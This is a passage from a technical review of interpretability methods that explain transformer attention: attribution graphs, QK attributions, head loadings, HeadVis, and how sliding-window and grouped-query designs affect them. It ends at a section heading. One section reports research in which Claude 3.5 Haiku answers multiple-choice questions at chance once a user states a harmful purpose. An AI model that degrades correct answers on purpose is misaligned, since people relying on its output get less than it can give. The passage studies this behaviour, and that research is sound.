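# Attributing attention in transformers with sliding-window, grouped-query and latent attention

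## Attribution graphs, frozen attention and why models changed their attention layers

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took to produce a particular output. Most of its nodes represent concepts that were active inside the model while it processed a prompt, and each arrow is labeled with a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another's value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have used these graphs to study how models recall facts, add numbers and refuse requests.

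Nearly every current language model is a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to move information from one word of a text to another. The standard attribution graph records what attention moved, but is known to omit why attention drew on one word rather than another. Meanwhile, developers have been redesigning attention because its original form needs very large amounts of computing resources on long texts, and interpretability methods were first developed for that form.

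### Inside an attention layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The MLPs process each position separately, and only the attention layers move information between positions.

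An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head works with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. To update position i, the query position, a head first computes a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. For every position j up to and including i, it also computes a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The W's are fixed matrices that the head learned in training. The dot product of query and key is the attention score of that pair of positions (up to a constant scaling):

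sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives attention weights αᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to one. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

Queries, keys and values are thus only intermediate results, and two matrix products describe the head completely. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there.

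Elhage and colleagues found a small flaw in one-layer models that shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK circuit sends attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into a higher probability for "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the attending word, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

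Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must put its attention somewhere even when no position holds useful information. Many heads put it on the first token of the text, and a position that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation and reports the same behaviour in older text models such as BERT and in vision transformers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention averaged over layers, and 83 percent in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful to the model. For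 attribution, sinks make a high attention weight weak evidence that a head moved information from a position, because the head passes on the weight times the OV circuit's output, and that output may be close to zero at a sink.

### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the attribution graph that most later work follows. It starts with two problems in the MLP. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, and the MLP is nonlinear, so we can't simply divide its output into contributions from each input.

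They therefore trained a stand-in, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. It uses a very large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token position. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream is the feature's pre-activation. If this exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active, and the transcoder adds the decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to its output. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. In the cross-layer variant that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for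 Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded easy cases, because the authors kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. A copy that differs this often is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the next step corrects it for one prompt at a time.

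The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records every head's attention weights, the normalisation denominators, and the gap at each layer and position between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The denominators measure the size of the residual stream, and the transformer divides the stream by them before each layer, which is also a nonlinear operation. The local replacement model treats all these quantities as constants, reusing the recorded weights and denominators and adding the gaps back in as "error nodes". Its output on this prompt therefore equals the original model's exactly. However, the error nodes influence other nodes, and the graph doesn't show what causes the errors.

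With those constants in place, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The graph has nodes for active features, for token embeddings, for errors and for candidate output tokens, the last measured by their logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token). The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Along a path, a step through the residual stream changes nothing, and a step through an attention head multiplies by the recorded weight αᵢⱼ and by that head's W_O W_V. The pre-activation of the target is then the sum of the edges that enter it:

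hₜ = Σₛ Aₛₜ

In an invented example, a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4. One head attends from the last position to that word with weight 0.5, and its OV circuit turns each unit of the feature into 0.3 units along the target's encoder vector. The edge weight is therefore 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If other features contribute 0.9 and an error node contributes 0.1, these contributions sum exactly to the target's pre-activation of 1.6.

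Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges by sending a gradient back through the model from one target node at a time, blocking it at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose around 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

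### What freezing keeps and what it loses

Freezing attention weights predates attribution graphs. Elhage and colleagues describe it as running the model twice: the first run collects the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. Without freezing, the function is not linear, because computing αᵢⱼ involves multiplying the stream at the query position by the stream at the key position, exponentiating the result, and dividing by a sum over positions. The resulting weight cannot be split into a separate contribution from each feature.

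Freezing attention makes it possible to account exactly for everything that passes through the OV circuits, but the prompt that Ameisen and colleagues use to introduce the method also shows what freezing loses. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the invented acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. These feed a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of "DAG". The researchers then tested this mechanism by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal value. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA_", as the graph implies.

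"National" has almost no influence in this graph. This seems odd, since the N already typed comes from "National" and the model has to continue from there. The authors hypothesize that the word contributes mainly by changing where heads attend. It might, for example, help mark "Digital" as the next word, though this is a guess, and the graph cannot record such an effect. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if a "National" feature had raised the attention weight on "Digital" from 0.1 to 0.5, it would be responsible for most of the 0.6 on that edge, but the graph would attribute all of it to "Digital".

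The perturbation experiments cannot settle the matter either, because Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. They report a rank correlation of 0.72, over 20 prompts, between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of deleting the first feature. This is decent support for the part of the computation that the graph covers, but it does not test effects that travel through attention patterns, which the experiments switch off.

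The paper's section "Missing Attention Circuits" reports that this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. One example involves repetition. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't explain how the model picked out that word. Earlier research on small models had already found the missing part, a type of attention head that attends to whatever followed the current word last time. On this example the newer method is arguably a step backwards, as the paper concedes.

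The other example is worse, because readers can't fill in the missing explanation from prior knowledge. The model gets a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features active around option B, but does not show how the model knew that B was right. The authors searched manually and found three features that fire on correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial role, but how attention uses them remained conjecture.

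They also say that they chose published case studies in which attention was not the crux. The method's successes are therefore a selected sample, so they don't show how often an arbitrary prompt would turn out like the acronym rather than the multiple-choice question.

An obvious fix is to attribute the attention scores as well. Each score is a product of two residual streams, so its natural units are pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. If each position has a hundred active features, one head's score involves 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also share one job, in which case no single head's scores fully explain it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) took this approach four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, with "QK attributions" for the feature pairs and "head loadings" for each head's share of an edge.

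### Freezing is still the default

That follow-up has not replaced the simpler practice of freezing attention. Google's open toolkit for its Gemma 3 models includes transcoders for every layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) recommend them for circuit analysis on the usual condition: the connections between two features become linear "if we freeze (or otherwise control) attention patterns". This wording allows other ways of controlling attention, but they name only freezing.

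*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) also freezes attention, but in attribution graphs for an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in a few steps. As in the local model described above, normalisation denominators and attention probabilities are fixed, and transcoders with an error term replace the MLPs. In the part of the network studied, words and image patches interact only through attention, and the graphs still trace this interaction when the attention probabilities are fixed. Over 20 target features, the share of attribution that came from the text fell from 89.9 percent at the first denoising step to 5.4 percent at the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

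Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that such a graph shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there. The graph has other gaps, which are sometimes more serious. For features in the image part of the model, error nodes carry 30 percent of the quantity that the pruned graph is meant to explain, and features carry 46 percent.

### The KV cache and four ways to spend less

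The cost that drove developers to change attention comes from how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and for each new token every head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Those do not change once the model has computed them, so it stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size is a simple product:

2 (a key and a value) × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

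A model with 96 layers (the depth of GPT-3), 96 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number would need 2 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4.7 megabytes, for each token. One user's conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up roughly 472 gigabytes. Computation time is also a problem, because the model's 9,216 heads must each compare a query with 100,000 keys to write the next token, which requires about 920 million dot products.

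Four design changes reduce different factors in these sums. The most direct is a sliding window, which limits the heads in some layers to the most recent tokens, so the cache in those layers stops growing. Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss place these layers between global layers, which still attend to the whole text. Attention sinks make windows risky. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that Xiao and colleagues found that a model's performance collapses on a continuous stream of text when the first few tokens drop out of its cache.

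In grouped-query attention, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, several query heads share one key head and one value head. If the 96 heads in the example shared 8 sets of keys and values, the 472 gigabytes would shrink to about 39. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one small vector per token and computes the keys and values of all heads from it. The fourth change, used in DeepSeek-V3.2, is to select a limited number of earlier tokens with a lightweight scoring step. The main attention heads then compare their queries only with those tokens, which mainly saves computation.

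For each of these designs, we need to know whether a frozen-attention graph still works and whether the attention scores become harder to explain. The graph works if, once the attention weights are held constant, a head's output is still a linear function of the residual stream at the positions it attends to, so that the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. In the original design, each head calculates a score from two residual streams using its own fixed matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K. A shared key, a compressed vector or a separate selection step changes this calculation, and therefore what an explanation of the score has to account for.

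## Claude 3.5 Haiku: explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which explains the attention weights that a frozen-attention graph treats as fixed.

### From one score to a table of terms

The derivation starts from the formula for the score, with W_QK short for W_Qᵀ W_K:

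sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

This expression is bilinear, so if we write each residual stream as a sum of parts, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. This applies to the score before the softmax, which would not preserve the sum.

The parts come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Here it reconstructs the residual stream itself:

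xᵢ = Σₘ aₘ(i) vₘ + b + eᵢ

In this sum, aₘ(i) is the activation of feature m at position i, and vₘ is that feature's decoder vector. The bias b is the same at every position, and the error eᵢ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Substituting the sum for both streams and multiplying out gives

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ(i) aₙ(j) (vₘᵀ W_QK vₙ) + terms with a bias or an error on at least one side

The terms add up to the score exactly because the sum includes the errors. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show the largest with a description of both features. If the model normalises the stream before it computes queries and keys, they first pass the feature vectors through a linear version of the normalisation.

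A large term between the query-side bias and a key feature means that the head favours tokens with that feature, whatever the query position holds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) similarly separates the average query and key from what is specific to each position. The term for the average query and average key shows whether a head attends to the whole sequence or mostly to the last few tokens.

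The table is easier to read when the score is concentrated in a few pairs of features. In an example text from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, one pair interacts far more strongly than any other. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which studies GPT-2, a small older model, describes a harder case in which attention can depend on the balance between many positive and negative interactions at each position. The paper leaves finding an interpretable description of that balance to future work.

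### What rotary position embedding changes

In the formula above, the same two streams would get the same score whether they were two tokens apart or two thousand. Many models add the missing information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before taking the dot product. If R(i) is the rotation at position i, the score becomes

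sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i)ᵀ R(j) W_K xⱼ = xᵢᵀ [W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K] xⱼ

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. For any given pair of positions, the matrix in brackets is fixed, so the score is still bilinear and the terms still sum to it. But the matrix changes with distance, so the same pair of features can contribute different amounts at different distances.

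Suppose a query feature and a key feature contribute 4 to the attention score at distance zero, and RoPE rotates them relative to each other by 0.1 radians per token of distance. Five tokens apart, they contribute 4 × cos(0.5), or about 3.5. Twenty tokens apart, they contribute 4 × cos(2), or about −1.7, so the same pair raises the score at five tokens and lowers it at twenty. A head with 128-dimensional queries and keys has 64 such rotations at different speeds, and a pair's contribution is the sum of the 64 resulting curves. A statement such as "this feature attends to that one" therefore needs to specify a distance.

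In a sidenote on RoPE, Kamath and colleagues observe that positional information from outside the residual stream will influence the scores, and they write that the basic premise "can be extended to all common attention architectures we are aware of". The algebra above supports this for RoPE. But they describe the calculation only for the standard attention layer and report no test on a named variant, so for sliding-window, grouped-query and latent attention they are claiming only that the extension should be possible.

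### A score does not explain the competition

An attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, but a table for one pair of positions contains nothing about the others. An invented prompt shows why this matters. It mentions Aunt Mary Sue and cousin Mary Lou, and it ends with "Aunt Mary". A head at the last token can attend to "Sue" or to "Lou", and its table for "Sue" is:

| | Key feature: "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature: "name of an aunt" |
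|---|---|---|
| Query feature: "Mary" | 3 | 0.2 |
| Query feature: "an aunt's name comes next" | 0.1 | 2 |

The four terms give "Sue" a score of 5.3. If "Lou" has a score of 3.3 and no other position matters, the softmax gives "Sue" a weight of

e^5.3 / (e^5.3 + e^3.3) ≈ 0.88

The largest term in the table, 3, is there because "Sue" follows "Mary", but it doesn't explain why the head prefers "Sue" to "Lou". "Lou" also follows "Mary", so its score includes the same term. Suppose the 3.3 for "Lou" consists of the same first column, 3 + 0.1, and another 0.2 from unrelated features. The first column then adds 3.1 to both scores and doesn't affect the choice between them. The head prefers "Sue" because of the second column.

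The table also doesn't determine the attention weight on "Sue", because that weight depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Lou" had scored 7.3, the weight on "Sue" would have been 12 percent with the same table. If a hundred other tokens had each scored 3.3, it would have been about 7 percent, which is a realistic concern in long texts.

For two candidate positions there is an exact remedy, since the softmax makes the logarithm of the ratio of their weights equal to the difference of their scores:

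ln(αᵢⱼ / αᵢₖ) = sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ

Subtracting one table from the other therefore explains why the head prefers j to k. The researcher still has to choose k, and a text of 100,000 tokens has many candidates. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so they look for them manually. Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* instead explains "relative attention", which replaces the softmax with a measure of how much a head prefers one token to the average of all the others.

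### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has thousands of heads, and each has a table for every pair of positions. Researchers can use head loadings, which measure each head's share of a graph edge, to decide which tables are worth reading.

This share is hard to compute in transcoder graphs because the two features at the ends of an edge can be many layers apart. At every layer in between, information can pass through any one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With H heads per layer and L layers, there are (H + 1)^L possible routes. For 96 heads and three layers, that is more than 900,000 routes, before counting the different token positions where a chain of heads could stop on the way. One backward pass gives the total over all routes but doesn't divide it among the heads.

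The solution is to place features so densely that no edge crosses more than one attention layer, which Kamath and colleagues call checkpointing. They experimented with three ways of doing it:

- replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders, sparse stand-ins whose features each use a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns;
- training SAEs on the output of every attention layer and adding their features to the transcoder graph;
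- training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers.

They chose residual-stream SAEs. With both alternatives, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

An edge between features in adjacent layers has three components, which run through the attention heads, through the MLP and straight along the residual stream. The attention component is a sum over heads. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the loading of head h is

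Lₕ = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ vₛ) αʰᵢⱼ

The bracket measures how far the head's OV circuit turns the source feature's direction into the target's, and the last factor is the recorded attention weight. The bracket keeps attention sinks from filling the list, even though they receive high weights.

To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues used residual-stream SAEs instead of transcoders. This leaves the real MLP between two layers of features, so attribution through it is no longer linear, as it was with transcoders. The edge is a gradient, which describes how the MLP responds to small changes around one particular input. Kamath and colleagues accept that attributions through MLPs may therefore be uninterpretable or specific to the prompt.

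The researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings and reads the QK attributions of those heads. The QK attributions are necessary because, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* points out, the features a head copies need not be the ones that determine where it attends.

### Aunt Sally and the opposite of "petit"

In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries the edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The original graph had left this edge unexplained. These heads have higher attention scores at "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

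They tested this by changing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where the QK circuits of the chosen heads read them, leaving unchanged what the heads would copy from that position. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The earlier perturbation experiments could not have detected this effect because they held attention fixed.

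The effect required steering between roughly 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads. The authors suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had not attended there compensates by starting to. In support of this, they report that they need to steer fewer than half as many heads if they freeze the attention patterns of all the others. If they are right, a list of the heads that carried an edge in one run does not fully predict what would happen without those heads.

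"Sally" can only attract attention as an aunt's name if the model has marked it as one. The model does this through edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. The same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. In these heads' scores, "first name" features at the query position interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the key position. These interactions can't be the whole mechanism, because in a text with several titled names, each name should attend to the title just before it. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

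In a variant of the prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model completes the name with "Sue". "Mary" features at the query position interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key position, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms are weak, as in the invented table above, so no single pair of directions can summarise the score. The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, and the authors call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

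In the antonym example, the model completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' with "grand". The graph from the earlier work contained edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers had suspected that some heads invert meanings, but could not confirm this or explain what would trigger them. Head loadings now showed that a limited group of heads carries these edges. Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side of those heads made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The word "contraire" therefore affects the answer partly by changing where the heads attend, an effect that has no edge in a graph with frozen attention patterns.

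### How the model picks a correct answer

For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the QK attributions supply the step missing from the original graph. In the heads that carry the edge, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with the query-side bias, which gives these heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. They also interact with query-side features that are active when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer, which strengthens this tendency.

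To check this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or option C. They changed the features only on the key side and report that the effect on the model's answer validated the mechanism.

The researchers then tried to trace what activates the "correct answer" features. The graph showed inputs from features for 1945 as the end of the war, on the answer's tokens, and from "end of World War 2" features on the question. At that point error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, and they could not trace the mechanism further. The method therefore explains how the model uses the features that mark 1945 as correct, but gives only limited evidence of how the model computes them.

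When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected process, in which the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the question. The features on "banana" that fed the two answers were fairly similar, and their differences did not explain the opposite answers, but different heads carried the edges.

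The two groups are called concordance heads and discordance heads. In a concordance head, "yellow" at the query position and "banana" at the key position raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In a discordance head, the signs are reversed. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". When a discordance head attends to "banana", it writes a "discordant statements" feature, which leads to "No". The comparison takes place in the QK circuit, so freezing attention would hide it completely.

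The researchers kept the yellow prompt but strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. Concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Steering had to be stronger to turn "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads than to turn "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. The researchers tentatively suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one mismatch is enough to reject it, while accepting it requires a match on every aspect.

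The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23?", features for numbers five apart are active at "23". Paired with the feature for "5", they raise the concordance heads' score and lower the discordance heads' score. When the researchers replaced 5 with 6, the signs reversed. Here too they saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum first, though they could have missed such a computation because the graph contains error nodes. The eigenvalues of W_QK provide support that doesn't depend on the dictionary. They indicate whether a head tends to match like with like, and they skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads.

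### Features that push attention away

Four months later, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used QK interactions in *Circuits Updates* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds an answer. They present the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Their dataset pairs each of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which the user announces a harmful purpose. The model answered every question correctly without that sentence, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the sentence was included.

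The model still seems to represent which option is correct, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases. The change occurs in the heads that normally select the answer. A feature that Goel and colleagues label "refuse and redirect" becomes active at the query position and interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. In one such head, this interaction is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" is negligible, so the refusal feature doesn't act on correctness directly.

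Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent, even when it was suppressed only on the query side of a subset of heads in the middle layers. On the key side, weakening "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably help, whereas strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. Competition in the softmax would explain the second result, since lowering the wrong option's score helps the correct option even if the correct option's score does not change. Goel and colleagues also found that error components interact with the refusal feature, but they had not characterised how.

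The model's accuracy of 48.1 percent is about what guessing would achieve, which suggests something weaker than knowing the answer and deliberately giving the wrong one. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would score near zero. Goel and colleagues also describe the attention patterns as muddled.

### From single prompts to whole heads

A QK attribution describes what a head did on one prompt. The same head may behave quite differently on other text, and Kamath and colleagues warn that their head labels apply only to the prompt they studied. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads across a large dataset.

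HeadVis computes several numbers for every head, such as an induction score, which is the average attention the head pays to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Researchers can use these numbers to find unusual heads, then browse the texts on which a head attends most strongly. The tool also projects the head's queries, keys and outputs onto a few main directions to show whether they form separate clusters. For any pair of tokens, it computes QK attributions and matching OV attributions for what the head copies. The features come from a crosscoder, a dictionary of 10 million features trained on several layers at once.

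The easiest of the four case studies is a head that handles rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attributions pair a feature for the "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then promotes another line break, as in a head that copies literally. Only the QK circuit differs from that of an ordinary induction head, because it matches a sound instead of a token.

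The next head was already known to help measure the width of a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) had described its role in how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens into which the tokenizer splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

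The year behaviour also exposed a weakness of QK attribution, which can identify features correctly without yielding a rule that predicts the head's behaviour on new input. On individual examples, the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit.

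The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a wider role. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. Sentiment classification and dialogues involved different features but showed a similar pattern, in which key features marked some content as relevant and query features indicated that the model was about to produce it. The head's key matrix also maps several "relevant content" features close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behaviour, but they say they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

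Controlled sentences helped most with the fourth head. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one city that didn't belong. In 98 percent, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Consistent with this, country queries in the QK circuit have an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of their own cities, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere, so the head suppresses attention between things that belong together.

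The same head was much harder to interpret on ordinary text. In a story about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The strongest pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature at the query position and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian charity and written that Zambian feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention patterns alone could not have explained this, because the relevant information in the residual stream at "a" was unrelated to the word itself.

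### What remains out of reach

Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they say they would miss any logic based on competition between keys. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token if the text contains it and to another kind otherwise, by scoring the first higher. They don't know how common such heads are. They add that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less, and those heads matter most for long contexts.

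The head may also be the wrong unit. One head can combine unrelated behaviours, as the line-width head does, and one behaviour might be spread over several heads, although Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of the latter in a real language model. Even a well-chosen unit could be complicated, since a head with 128 numbers per query can match up to 128 independent directions, while earlier work has interpreted objects with roughly two to six. If some heads need most of their directions, a short list of feature pairs will always omit much of their behaviour.

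Anthropic does not appear to have published QK attributions for any model newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku by mid-2026. Its July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, focuses on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the words the model is likely to produce, averaged over many texts. The lens is used to find concepts a model is ready to put into words rather than to explain why a head attended to a token.

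Outside Anthropic, the main obstacle to splitting attention scores into feature pairs is the need for a dictionary of trained features. Anthropic released the HeadVis interface as *headvis*, an unmaintained reference version, along with a demo on Gemma 3 1B, but users must supply their own trained features to split scores this way. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data. These dashboards show attention patterns and metrics such as the induction score. Coverage depends on the model's design. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Neuronpedia's *Attention Visualizer* lists heads only in the layers with full attention, which are every fourth layer.

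## Gemma and gpt-oss: sliding-window layers between global layers

A sliding window is the easiest of the four designs to include in the algebra of attribution, because it only limits which positions a head can attend to. Google's Gemma models from Gemma 2 onwards and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models place sliding-window layers between global ones. They differ in how many global layers they have and how long the window is.

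Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes models that alternate local and global layers. A local layer covers the latest 4,096 tokens and a global layer covers 8,192, the longest text the models accept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with five local layers before each global one and a window of 1,024 tokens. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, so its global layers, counting from 0, are 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss models alternate local and global layers, as Gemma 2 does, but with a window of 128 tokens.

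| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local layers per global layer | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Window (tokens) | 4,096 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Longest text (tokens) | 8,192 | 128K (32K for the 1B model) | 131,072 |
| RoPE in local layers | base 10,000 | base 10,000 | standard |
| RoPE in global layers | base 10,000 | base 1,000,000, rescaled | extended with YaRN |
| Change to the score or softmax | soft-capping | query-key normalisation | learned sink |

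Sliding-window layers greatly reduce the memory needed for keys and values. At 131,072 tokens, Gemma 3 12B stores keys and values for all positions in 8 layers and for 1,024 positions in each of the other 40, which is about 17 percent of what 48 global layers would store. This seems to do little harm to the model's predictions, since Google DeepMind found almost no change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, even with seven local layers per global one.

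The two kinds of layer in Gemma 3 also rotate queries and keys at different speeds. RoPE groups the d dimensions of a head into pairs, and pair i turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, where θ is the base in the table. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base, and the slowest turns by roughly 1/θ radians. With a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair would make about two full turns over 131,072 tokens. With a base of one million, about 15 percent of the pairs turn by less than one radian over that distance, so a head can use these pairs to match features in nearly the same way anywhere in the text.

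A QK attribution therefore has to use the rotary base of the layer it describes. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) reports that the full-attention layers in Gemma 4 rotate only a quarter of the pairs. The contribution of two features through the remaining pairs does not depend on the distance between tokens.

### Counting hops

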